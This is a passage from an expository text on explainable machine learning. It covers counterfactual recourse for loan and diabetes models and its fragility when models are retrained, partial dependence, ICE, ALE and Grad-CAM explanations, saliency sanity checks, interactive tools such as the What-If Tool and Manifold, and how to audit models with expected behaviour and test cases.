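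No doctor would advise a patient to raise their blood pressure, because doing so does nothing about their glucose and could harm them. The counterfactual is still correct, because the model would have changed its prediction. It describes a pattern the model learned from past patients, which doesn't have to reflect what causes diabetes. The counterfactual is useful to the person who built the model because it reveals behaviour that a clinician would want to question, but the patient would be better off without it.

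The safest remedy is to prevent such patterns during training. If the builders required that predicted risk never fall as blood pressure rises, no counterfactual could recommend higher blood pressure. Locking the feature only hides the problem, because the next counterfactual will change other features but still come from a model that predicts lower risk when blood pressure is higher.

A counterfactual explanation is more useful to a credit applicant than to the patient, because the lender's model itself makes the decision. The lender still needs to know whether the pattern is causal, since it loses money if applicants improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

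### From a feature to something a person can do

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list several conditions that must hold before a counterfactual explanation can help anyone. The most basic is that people can work out what action to take from only the name of a feature.

Suppose the refused applicant owes 6,000 on cards with a total limit of 10,000, and the lender tells them to reduce their utilisation to 45%. They could repay 1,500, or they could persuade the card company to raise the limit to about 13,300 and repay nothing, which would change the model's prediction without making them a safer borrower. Or they might close a spare card with a limit of 2,000, thinking that having fewer cards looks more responsible. That would raise their utilisation to 75% and lower their approval probability to 14%.

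The lender's advice also makes the unstated assumption that everything else stays the same. If the applicant repays the 1,500 by skipping another bill, the months since their last missed payment fall from 20 to 0, and their probability ends up at 31%, barely above where it started. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone takes a better-paid job because a lender asked for more income, then loses the loan because their length of employment resets to zero. Time can also help. If the applicant takes six months to pay down the cards without missing any bills, a utilisation of 49% will be enough by then.

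Barocas and colleagues also object to scaling features by their spread in the data. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard the changes are for a particular person. In the credit example, if the lender's applicants had similar utilisation, with a spread of 8 points instead of 20, the distance for lowering it would be 1.875, and raising income would become the nearest change at 1.8. The advice would then be much harder to follow, even though the applicant and the formula had not changed.

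In many models, increasing a feature can raise the score over one range and lower it over another. A model could give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years and lower scores after five, so someone who takes too long to follow the advice could lose the benefit. Lenders also usually decide on an interest rate as well as on approval, so a counterfactual for getting any loan may not show how to get a cheap one.

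Even when all the assumptions hold, there is more than one correct answer, because any combination of changes that adds 0.9 to the applicant's z is enough, such as earning 6 thousand more and lowering utilisation by 10 points. Ustun and colleagues therefore propose a flipset, a list with the easiest action for each combination of features. One person in their credit data could get approval by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance, among other options. With many features, the full list could be far too long to send, so someone has to choose which options the applicant sees.

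The lender usually makes that choice, and can make it in its own interest or without much thought. Asking applicants which features they can change, and how easily, would produce better advice than any default distance. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can always put their constraints into words, but even a rough answer would rule out much useless advice.

They also see a risk in looking only for easy changes. If a refusal depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, a counterfactual that mentions only card utilisation will leave them thinking they could have changed the outcome. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, which are the factors that counted most against the applicant, changeable or not. A lender that wants to be honest and helpful should send these reasons along with the counterfactual.

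### Advice that fails when the model changes

Paying off debt takes months, and lenders may retrain their models in that time. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies right at the threshold. Suppose that by the time the applicant has reduced their utilisation to 45%, retraining has changed the weight on utilisation from −0.06 to −0.065. Their probability of approval is now 44%, and the lender refuses them even though they did what it told them. They would have needed to reach 41.5%, so the greedy search's answer of 40%, which looked wasteful before, would still have led to approval.

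Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for them, and tested each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. The eight kinds of change included retraining on resampled data, a different random starting point, and a different architecture. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid between 52% and 68% of the time, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate, 52%, was on the same type of home equity data that Gomez and colleagues used for their credit case.

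Several methods try to build in a safety margin. RobX tests random points around a candidate answer and, if the model's output is too low or too variable there, moves the candidate towards a stable approved case from the training data. BetaRCE, published in 2025, trains a set of alternative models, 32 in this test, and looks for an answer that will very probably satisfy most models of that kind. APΔS makes small random changes to the model's parameters and requires the answer to survive nearly all of them. These are the results on the home equity data:

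| Method | Still valid after a model change | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest case in the data | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strictest setting | 100% | 1.37 |

Full protection required input changes more than twice as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. The strictest version of RobX made them another 40% larger without improving robustness. APΔS provided robustness without larger input changes on only some datasets. On breast cancer data, its counterfactuals remained valid after 59% of all model changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. Its guarantee covers small shifts in the parameters, which altered about 1% of the models' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered about 5%. A company that buys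 a "robust" method should therefore ask which model changes the seller tested and compare them with how its own team updates models.

In their tests, Kostrzewa and Zięba used only numeric features and neural networks. They also didn't require that a person be able to make the suggested changes, so some of the robust counterfactuals may be impossible to act on.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also relies on a group of plausible models, and it lets the user choose how robust the explanation should be. A single setting fixes the minimum average probability that the models must assign to the desired outcome. A lender could set this minimum higher for an applicant who expects to need a year to make the suggested changes and lower for one who will be back next week.

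Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to the whole approach because it burdens the applicant so that the lender can stay free to change its model. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they found that more robust advice generally pushed people towards regions of the data where most people are approved. Those regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so robust advice leaves people with fewer options and can widen gaps between groups.

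They propose instead that the lender do some of the work. Retraining can produce many models that are about equally accurate, and the lender can deploy one under which its earlier advice still holds. If a piece of advice has probability p of holding under one randomly chosen model, the probability that it holds under at least one of k such models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three candidate models, a 50% chance rises to 87.5%. Developers often train several models anyway, so the extra work is modest.

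However, the formula applies to one person, and the lender has to choose one model for everybody. A candidate model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues therefore chose the model that kept the largest share of past advice valid. Choosing from 10 candidates helped, and choosing from 100 helped more, but some advice still failed. The method also protects applicants only at the lender that uses it, whereas someone who reaches a utilisation of 40% will look better to other lenders too.

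A promise would be simpler than any of these methods. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have argued for treating a counterfactual as a commitment, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. No lender would want to be bound by this indefinitely, especially in a recession. But a lender could honor its advice for a limited time, such as six months, so that the applicant could stop at 45%. It would have to accept the cost of a few loans that the new model would have narrowly refused.

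## Visual explanations: plots, heatmaps and interactive tools

A counterfactual explanation covers one applicant. To judge the lender's model as a whole, an analyst needs to see its predictions for thousands of applicants, which a chart can show on one screen. The simplest charts plot the model's output against one feature. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Interactive tools let the analyst edit a case or select a group and see the result at once.

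### Partial dependence and ICE plots

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one line for each applicant. To draw the line for income, the software replaces the applicant's income with 20 thousand, then 30 thousand and so on, leaves the other features alone, and asks the model for a new probability each time. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these lines. At each value v of the feature, it is:

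PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

Here f is the model's output, n is the number of applicants, and the sum runs over all of them. With only the refused applicant and the average applicant from the credit example, the calculation gives:

| Income (thousands) | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 55% | 37% |
| 30 | 29% | 67% | 48% |
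| 40 | 40% | 77% | 58% |
| 50 | 52% | 85% | 69% |
| 60 | 65% | 90% | 77% |

Both lines rise, so the average describes them fairly well. But an average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a black-box model treats the length of a loan differently for employees and for self-employed people, and each group makes up half of the applicants:

| Loan term | Employees | Self-employed | Partial dependence |
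|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 6 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The ICE lines cross in the middle, showing that the loan term can change anyone's probability by 20 points. The partial dependence plot is a flat line at 50%, so an analyst who saw only that plot would conclude that the model ignores the term. It is therefore good practice to draw the ICE lines behind the average. With thousands of applicants, the lines merge into a solid block, so analysts usually draw a random sample, or start every line at zero to make differences in slope stand out. They can then colour the lines by another feature, such as type of employment, to identify the groups.

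### Accumulated local effects

Like interventional Shapley values, ICE and partial dependence plots can rely on unrealistic combinations of features, because the software computes a prediction for every applicant at every income on the plot. Partial dependence plots then average these predictions with equal weight, including any for an applicant who earns 20 thousand and has a millionaire's savings.

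Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Apley and Zhu describe in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2020), avoid most of these combinations by moving each applicant only a short distance:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of applicants in each.
2. For each applicant in an interval, compute the model's output at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and take the difference.
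3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval upwards, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Suppose one interval runs from 25 to 35 thousand and contains the refused applicant, and the next runs from 35 to 45 thousand and contains the average applicant. Crossing the first interval raises the refused applicant's probability by 10 points, and crossing the second raises the average applicant's by 9, so the ALE curve rises by 19 points in total. Partial dependence would move both people across the whole range and give a rise of 21 points. The difference is small because the lender's formula is smooth, but it can be large for a black-box model that behaves erratically where it had no training data.

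An ALE curve is still an average, so it would be just as flat as the partial dependence curve in the loan term example. It also depends on interval width, since narrow intervals contain few applicants and make the curve jagged, while wide ones hide detail. An analyst who suspects opposite effects should look at ICE lines, and one with strongly correlated features should add an ALE plot.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

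A small image has about 50,000 pixels, so a separate curve for each would be useless. A heatmap instead colours the regions that contributed most to a prediction. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2017), is one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional networks, in which many filters each search the image for one learned pattern and record on a coarse grid where they found it. The method has four steps:

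1. Run the image through the network and save the grid from each filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for every cell, meaning how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each grid to get a weight for that filter.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the results together, set negative totals to zero, and stretch the grid over the image.

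Here is the arithmetic for an imaginary pneumonia network with three filters and a grid of four cells:

| Filter | Weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal marker | 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy patch | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Clear lung | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **3** | **−1** | **2** | **−0.5** |
| **Heatmap** | | **3** | **0** | **2** | **0** |

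The brightest corner contains a metal marker and no lung tissue, which should worry a radiologist. Zech and colleagues saw something similar in heatmaps for a network they had trained to recognise hospitals. The corners of the X-rays contributed strongly to its predictions, and in individual images the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

Real filters have no labels, so the viewer sees only the bottom row of the table. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the network detected an infection or the texture of one hospital's scanner. Rudin gives an example in which the heatmaps for classifying the same photograph as a Siberian husky and as a flute look much alike. The heatmap is also coarse. In ResNet-50, a common network, the last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in a standard image. Because Grad-CAM sets negative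 totals to zero, the heatmap omits evidence against the class, such as the clear lung on the right of the table.

### Sanity checks for heatmaps

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the parameters erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains its predictions ought to change. In the second, they compared the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

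Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change when a network's layers are randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Heatmaps from these two methods barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. Both behave somewhat like an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A crisp outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the prediction "bird", so a viewer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

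Later work has cast doubt on using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the failures may come from the tasks. If the object is the only informative thing in the picture, a good heatmap may highlight it for almost any network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that uninformative maps resembling random noise score very well, because noise always changes. It also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower layers largely in place, so even a faithful heatmap should change only partly. A company should still be wary of a method that fails the test, but passing is very weak evidence that a method is faithful.

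Medical images provide a more practical test because radiologists can mark where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with human experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best at locating disease, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. But a misplaced heatmap may still be faithful to the network, which may itself have relied on the wrong region.

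The most discouraging result for audits comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a planted shortcut, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts with no visible location, such as a slight blur of the background. Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted shortcuts that the model didn't use. The metal token was easier to detect because it is a visible object in a corner. If the hospitals' scanners had differed only in contrast, the heatmap might well have covered the lungs and looked reassuring.

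### Editing cases in the What-If Tool

Interactive tools are meant to help users explore questions that come up after they have seen a static chart. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's open-source program for exploring a trained model without access to its internals. The user loads the model and a set of cases, and the tool shows each case as a dot. The user can sort, colour and group the dots by any feature or by whether the prediction was right. If the user loads two models, the tool plots one model's scores against the other's, so cases far from the diagonal are those the models score very differently.

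Clicking on a dot opens a list of the case's values. The user can change any of them and run the model again, or ask for the nearest real case in the data with the other outcome. Most counterfactual methods use invented profiles instead. Suppose the approved applicant nearest to the refused one earns 33 thousand, uses 50% of their credit limit and missed a payment 26 months ago, which gives a probability of 52%. The user can copy these differences one at a time. Lowering utilisation to 50% gives a probability of 43%, and raising income as well gives 46%. The probability reaches 52% only when the time since the missed payment is also extended by six months. Because the neighbour is a real case, its profile is plausible, but it usually differs in more features than are needed to change the outcome.

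Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool with census data and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had a capital gain of $3,411 and a score of 0.336. Raising the gain to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991. But the most similar person with a positive prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. The partial dependence plot showed why both could score higher. The network had learned that a small gain indicates a low income, a large gain indicates a high one, and zero is not a clear sign of either.

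The plot could easily have missed this dip, because the tool by default computes the curve at only ten evenly spaced points. Gains in the data go up to $100,000, so the points would be about $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,411 could fall between the first two. To avoid this, the user has to choose a narrower range.

Another tab shows error rates and lets the user move the decision threshold. The user can set the cost of a wrong approval relative to a wrong refusal, and the tool finds the threshold with the lowest total cost on the loaded cases. It can also set a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a chosen definition of fairness. In the census example, giving the same share of men and women a positive prediction required a higher threshold for men and a lower one for women. An American lender couldn't simply adopt such thresholds, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids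 treating applicants differently by sex, but the thresholds show how large the disparity is.

The tool was most useful for finding bugs. A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test cases and a model already in use, and noticed that the curve for one feature was flat for every case they looked at, though they had expected the feature to matter a great deal. A fault in the company's code had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use, and nobody had noticed for some time. Per-case curves were essential because an average curve could also be flat if opposite effects cancelled out.

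In a second case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement and saw that one nearly always predicted higher values. The code that prepared that version's data had swapped the first and last measurements. The test data contained the same mistake, so the error rates had looked reasonable.

A third case needs more caution. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a linear model on Boston police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. For many records, ignoring date and time, the nearest case with the other outcome differed only in the officer's ID number, and the students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, race or gender. The tool's distance measure favours that result. When two cases differ in a categorical feature, the tool adds to their distance the probability that two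 random cases share a value for that feature. For a feature with two equally common values, such as gender in a balanced dataset, that is 0.5. For 500 equally active officers, it would be 0.002, so changing the officer would add 1/250 as much distance as changing the gender. The officer clearly affected those predictions, but comparing the officer's influence with that of other features needs a different test.

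### Comparing models in Manifold

Hong and colleagues' interviewees compared models constantly but had no standard tool for it. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that Uber built for this purpose. The tool's main chart places each case by the scores that two models give it for one class, such as "approve". A case goes in the top right if both models chose that class and in the bottom left if neither did. The other two corners contain the disagreements, and colour shows whether the class was correct. A lender about to replace its model could quickly see which applicants the old version would approve but the new one would refuse.

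The user then draws a loop around a suspicious group, and a second screen ranks the features by how differently they are distributed in that group and in another. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of the first group in each range of the feature, and q is the share of the second. Suppose 80% of wrongly refused applicants have high card utilisation, compared with 40% of the others. Then D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. If income were above the median for 50% of the first group and 45% of the second, D would be only 0.005. Utilisation would top the list, so the analyst would examine it first. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a difference may not be the cause of the errors, so the analyst has to change the model and test it again.

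One of their users did this with data on bicycle rentals. The two best models overestimated some cases and underestimated others, and the two groups differed most in hour, temperature and wind speed. The user turned these differences into new features and trained another model to correct the errors, which reduced the error measure from 0.357 to 0.341. Part of the gain may have come from adding another model, since the paper reports no result for that model without the new features.

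The open-source release instead sorts cases automatically into segments on which the models perform similarly, according to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *uber/manifold*. Zhang and colleagues had argued against such clustering because users struggled to understand why certain cases were grouped together. The automatic version is quicker to use, but an analyst may have to explain to an auditor what a particular segment consists of.

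### Testing a rule in DECE

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) uses counterfactuals to test general claims about a model. The user selects ranges in a table to define a rule, such as "the model predicts that patients under 40 with glucose below 100 are healthy". DECE then searches for counterexamples by letting one feature at a time take any value, keeping the others within the selected ranges, and looking for changes that flip the prediction. A counterexample inside the ranges disproves the rule, and charts below each feature help the user decide where to narrow the ranges.

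In the paper's diabetes scenario, the rule initially covered 167 of 768 patients, all predicted healthy, but DECE found many counterexamples with a high body mass index. Others had an extreme number of pregnancies or a blood pressure of zero, which was probably a missing value. After three rounds of narrowing, the rule covered 86 patients and DECE found no more counterexamples. This doesn't prove that there are none, because DECE searches by following the model's gradients and may miss some.

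The model also seemed to treat low blood pressure as a sign of diabetes, and the pattern persisted in a second model trained on cleaned data. The scenario's fictional user looks for a medical explanation, finds a diabetes complication that can lower blood pressure, and counts this as new knowledge. This is a risky way to use a visual tool, because a similar pattern produced ViCE's advice to raise a patient's blood pressure, and a search of the medical literature will turn up an explanation for most patterns. A clinician would want evidence from patients before believing such an explanation.

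DECE's credit scenario is more convincing. Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network on the German credit data and examined people with good jobs and above-moderate savings who wanted a car loan. The model rated all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women as good risks. But in the counterfactuals, which kept the other features within the group's ranges, a man's loan had to exceed 10,000 marks before the model rated him a bad risk, while some women became bad risks below 6,000. The women were much closer to refusal, which approval rates can't show because they count someone just above the threshold the same as someone far above it.

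### The homeowner in ViCE

ViCE is for people such as loan officers who have to explain a single decision. It shows each feature as a column, with shading for how common each value is in the data and a mark for the applicant's value. Arrows show the changes its greedy search found, and a padlock on each column lets the user exclude that feature from the search.

Gomez and colleagues demonstrate it on the HELOC data, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. HELOC stands for home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the borrower's house. The data describe applications from real homeowners, and the model predicts whether a borrower will avoid ever being 90 days late with a payment. One feature, the External Risk Estimate, is a summary of risk and strongly predicts the outcome. Because applicants can't change it directly, Gomez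 and colleagues lock it from the start.

The homeowner with a 29% probability of being a good risk was chosen arbitrarily from these data, which show that this person had indeed fallen behind. Sorting the columns showed that the applicant was most unusual in how much of their revolving credit they used, how many of their accounts had never been overdue, and how recently they had been overdue. They stood out on these features even among other bad risks.

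ViCE's first set of changes for this applicant included slightly more credit inquiries. After Gomez and colleagues locked the time-based features, ViCE found no changes that would alter the prediction. When they then unlocked the External Risk Estimate, ViCE returned a large change in it. They concluded that the model relies heavily on time-based features for this applicant.

They called the first set of changes manageable, but the advice on inquiries deserved more suspicion. Lenders make an inquiry when someone applies for credit, and several in a short period usually count against the applicant. Someone who followed this advice would apply for more loans in the hope of looking safer. An ICE plot would be the natural next step. If this applicant's line rises with the number of inquiries, the model has learned a relationship that a credit analyst should question.

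Later tools give the user more control. *Interactive Visualization of Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that works with any method of generating counterfactuals, and demonstrates it on customer retention data. *Counterfactual Explorer*, a notebook program built on DiCE, lets users set how hard each feature is to change. They should use this option because the default weights come from the spread of the data, which in the program's census example makes age about three times easier to change than weekly working hours.

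### Groups of applicants in AdViCE

AdViCE applies the same search to many cases at once and is meant for builders. The user first filters the data into two groups by the model's score, by whether the prediction was correct, or by feature ranges. They then compare the groups' distributions side by side in each column. Finally, they look at the counterfactuals, drawn as curved arrows, to see which changes would flip the predictions in each group.

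Gomez and colleagues returned to the HELOC data and first compared everyone the model accepted with everyone it rejected. The External Risk Estimate, the months since the last late payment, and the use of revolving credit separated the groups most clearly. Most accepted applicants fell into a single narrow range on each feature.

They then compared the accepted applicants who turned out to be good risks with the bad ones. The two groups looked almost identical, which explains why the model confused them. They differed most clearly in their External Risk Estimate, which was between 80 and 82 for more than half of the good risks but less than a fifth of the bad ones.

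Almost all of the counterfactuals included Average Months in File, the average age of a person's credit accounts, a pattern that the distributions had not shown. Gomez and colleagues consider this a problem because it means that the model's decisions depend mainly on two features that applicants can't quickly improve. This is a fair criticism of the model as a source of advice, but it isn't evidence that the model predicts badly, since a long credit history may well indicate a reliable borrower.

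How often a feature appears also depends on the greedy search. One step in average account age could mean waiting a year or more, but the search treats it as no harder than one step in any other feature. Unlike ViCE, AdViCE can't lock features while the user is exploring, so Gomez and colleagues couldn't check whether other routes to acceptance existed. They list this as a shortcoming.

The odd advice about inquiries also reappeared. For rejected applicants, AdViCE suggested increases that would take them past the values typical of accepted applicants. Gomez and colleagues suggest that either the model learned a distorted profile of a good applicant or they set the search limits too loosely. A third possibility, worth checking first, is that the model treated special codes in FICO's data as ordinary values. The data use negative numbers to mark cases such as having no inquiries or no late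 payments on record. A model that reads these codes as real quantities can learn a false pattern, as could have happened with the blood pressures of zero in the diabetes data.

### How much evidence there is that the tools help

Most of the evidence comes from the people who built the tools:

| Tool | What the user does | Practical limit | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Edits cases, finds the nearest case with the other outcome, moves thresholds | About 100,000 rows in 2019 | Several rounds of usability studies; three case studies |
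| Manifold | Compares pairs of models and the features behind their errors | 10,000 to 15,000 rows recommended | Two case studies; feedback from ten practitioners |
| DECE | Tests a rule about a group | About ten features on screen; two outcomes | Three scenarios; interviews with three medical students |
| ViCE | Looks for changes to one case and locks features | About 30 features; two outcomes | Worked use case |
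| AdViCE | Filters and compares two groups | About 30 features; two outcomes | Worked use case |

ViCE and AdViCE have the weakest supporting evidence. Each tool's designers used it themselves on data they chose, which shows that it works as intended but not that a loan officer or an engineer would reach the same findings. A bank's model may have hundreds of features, and sorting them to show the top 30 hides the rest. Neither tool can handle more than two outcomes, such as when a lender offers several interest rates.

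User testing revealed problems that the designers had missed. Wexler and colleagues had four teams and eight individuals at Google try an early version of their tool, and later ran workshops with five beginners and with more than 70 people at Harvard. In one version, moving the threshold instantly rearranged all the dots. This is normally considered good design, but users found the constant movement confusing, so the designers replaced it with simple tables and curves. Manifold's negative axes, which look like negative probabilities, puzzled two data scientists at Uber.

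Three medical students explored DECE for 20 minutes after a 30-minute introduction. One misread a line as a range of values. Two had doubts about patients using the tool alone because patients' knowledge varies so much, but all three saw potential in doctors and patients using it together.

Lopes, Soares and colleagues (2025) interviewed prospective users before designing Explain-ML, the tool presented in *A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning*. In a formal user study, six people then tried it on a model that classifies text. The participants called it very useful and said they would like to use it in their daily work. The paper also reviews other systems, and fewer than half of the 24 in its table, which includes Explain-ML, had a formal evaluation or case study with users.

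The satisfaction of six users is some evidence that a tool is useful, but it is a poor measure of how well the tool helps people find faults. None of these studies compared people who had the tool with people who had only ordinary charts. A company could run that test itself by planting a known fault in a model, such as a feature that never reaches it, and giving one group of analysts the tool and another only ordinary charts. It could then count how many in each group find the fault and measure how long they take.

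### Which tools are still maintained

The best-known tools available to firms in 2026 have changed little in years. The What-If Tool's latest release, version 1.8.1, dates from 12 October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*. PyPI's *witwidget*, the download page for the notebook version, still listed it as the current version in November 2026. When a user asked about an unsupported use in November 2022 on the tool's official forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, a Google developer replied that there were no plans to add such features. In May 2025 the code was still open for changes, but the last change dated from September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the What-If Tool as flexible but notes that integrating it requires programming skills.

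Manifold is in a similar state. Uber had used it within its own machine learning platform before releasing the code in January 2020 (Li, 2020, *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning*). By May 2025, the code had last been changed three months earlier and had 83 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms. DECE, ViCE and AdViCE began as research prototypes. Researchers still discuss them, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes DECE as an advanced method, but academic attention doesn't keep software maintained.

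Paid services can be shut down too. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. A lender that uses it for the reasons in its refusal letters needs a replacement before then. Before switching, the lender should run both systems on the same applicants, because a different default baseline in the replacement could change which reason comes first even though the model is the same.

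It is harder to establish what firms use instead, because the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported methods rather than products. Feature importance and Shapley values were the most common, and both take only a few lines of code with open-source libraries. scikit-learn draws partial dependence and ICE plots, the SHAP library has its own charts, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox combines error analysis, feature importance and DiCE's counterfactuals in one dashboard. The most likely replacement for a dedicated visual tool is therefore a notebook that calls several such libraries, although the survey doesn't confirm this. A notebook is less convenient for a loan officer, but a team can save the code with the model and redraw the same charts after each retraining.

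## Auditing a model with test cases and counterfactuals

A few hours with a visual tool can reveal a dozen odd patterns in a model, many of them harmless. An audit is a planned search for the ones that matter. The auditors write down how the model should behave, test it on chosen cases, compare its errors across groups, and then explain and test any surprising results. Ideally they didn't build the model, for the same reason that SR 26-2 calls for challenge from independent experts.

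### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

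A less accurate model made of readable rules had learned from the same project's data that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

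A hospital that followed such a model could have sent asthmatic patients home, even though earlier asthmatic patients had survived because hospitals admitted them. Testing the model on patients left out of the training data couldn't reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

The researchers knew how to repair the neural network, for example by removing the asthma feature. They still rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct the weight by hand.

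Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, a close relative of the EBM, on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients receive care sooner. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating this before editing the model.

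### Expected behaviour and test cases

An audit should start with domain experts writing down what the model should do, in statements that a test could contradict. The lender's credit analysts might write that a higher income should never lower the approval probability, and that nobody without an income should get a loan. The doctors on the pneumonia project would presumably have written that asthma raises risk. The experts should do this before anyone looks at the model's behaviour, because people who see the behaviour first can usually find a reason for it, like the fictional DECE user who found a medical explanation for an odd blood pressure pattern. It is a bad sign if the experts can't agree on what to expect, or if nobody can say why a feature is in the model.

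The auditors then build test cases with known answers. Some are ordinary applicants whom any analyst would approve or refuse. Others are edge cases, such as extreme values, missing entries and rare combinations. The credit formula gives bad results on two of these.

One test case is an applicant with no income and no card debt who missed a payment this month. Their z is 0.4, which gives an approval probability of 60%, so the lender would approve someone who has no means of repaying. A likely cause is that the training data contained few people without an income, so training did little to correct the formula for them.

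The other is an applicant who has never missed a payment. There is no date to count from, so the software might record 0 months, the worst possible value. If the average applicant had this record, their z would be 0 instead of 1.2, and one more point of card utilisation would lead to a refusal. Caruana and colleagues found a similar problem in the pneumonia data, where 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 because the data used 0 for any rate that was normal or unmeasured.

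Any wrong answer on a test case needs an explanation, but a perfect score is reassuring only if someone other than the model's builders chose the cases.

### Comparing errors across groups

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a very poor one for a small group. Suppose the lender runs its model on 1,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, of whom 900 were employees and 100 were self-employed. If the model would have refused 90 of the employees and 30 of the self-employed, its error rate is 12% overall, but 10% for employees and 30% for the self-employed.

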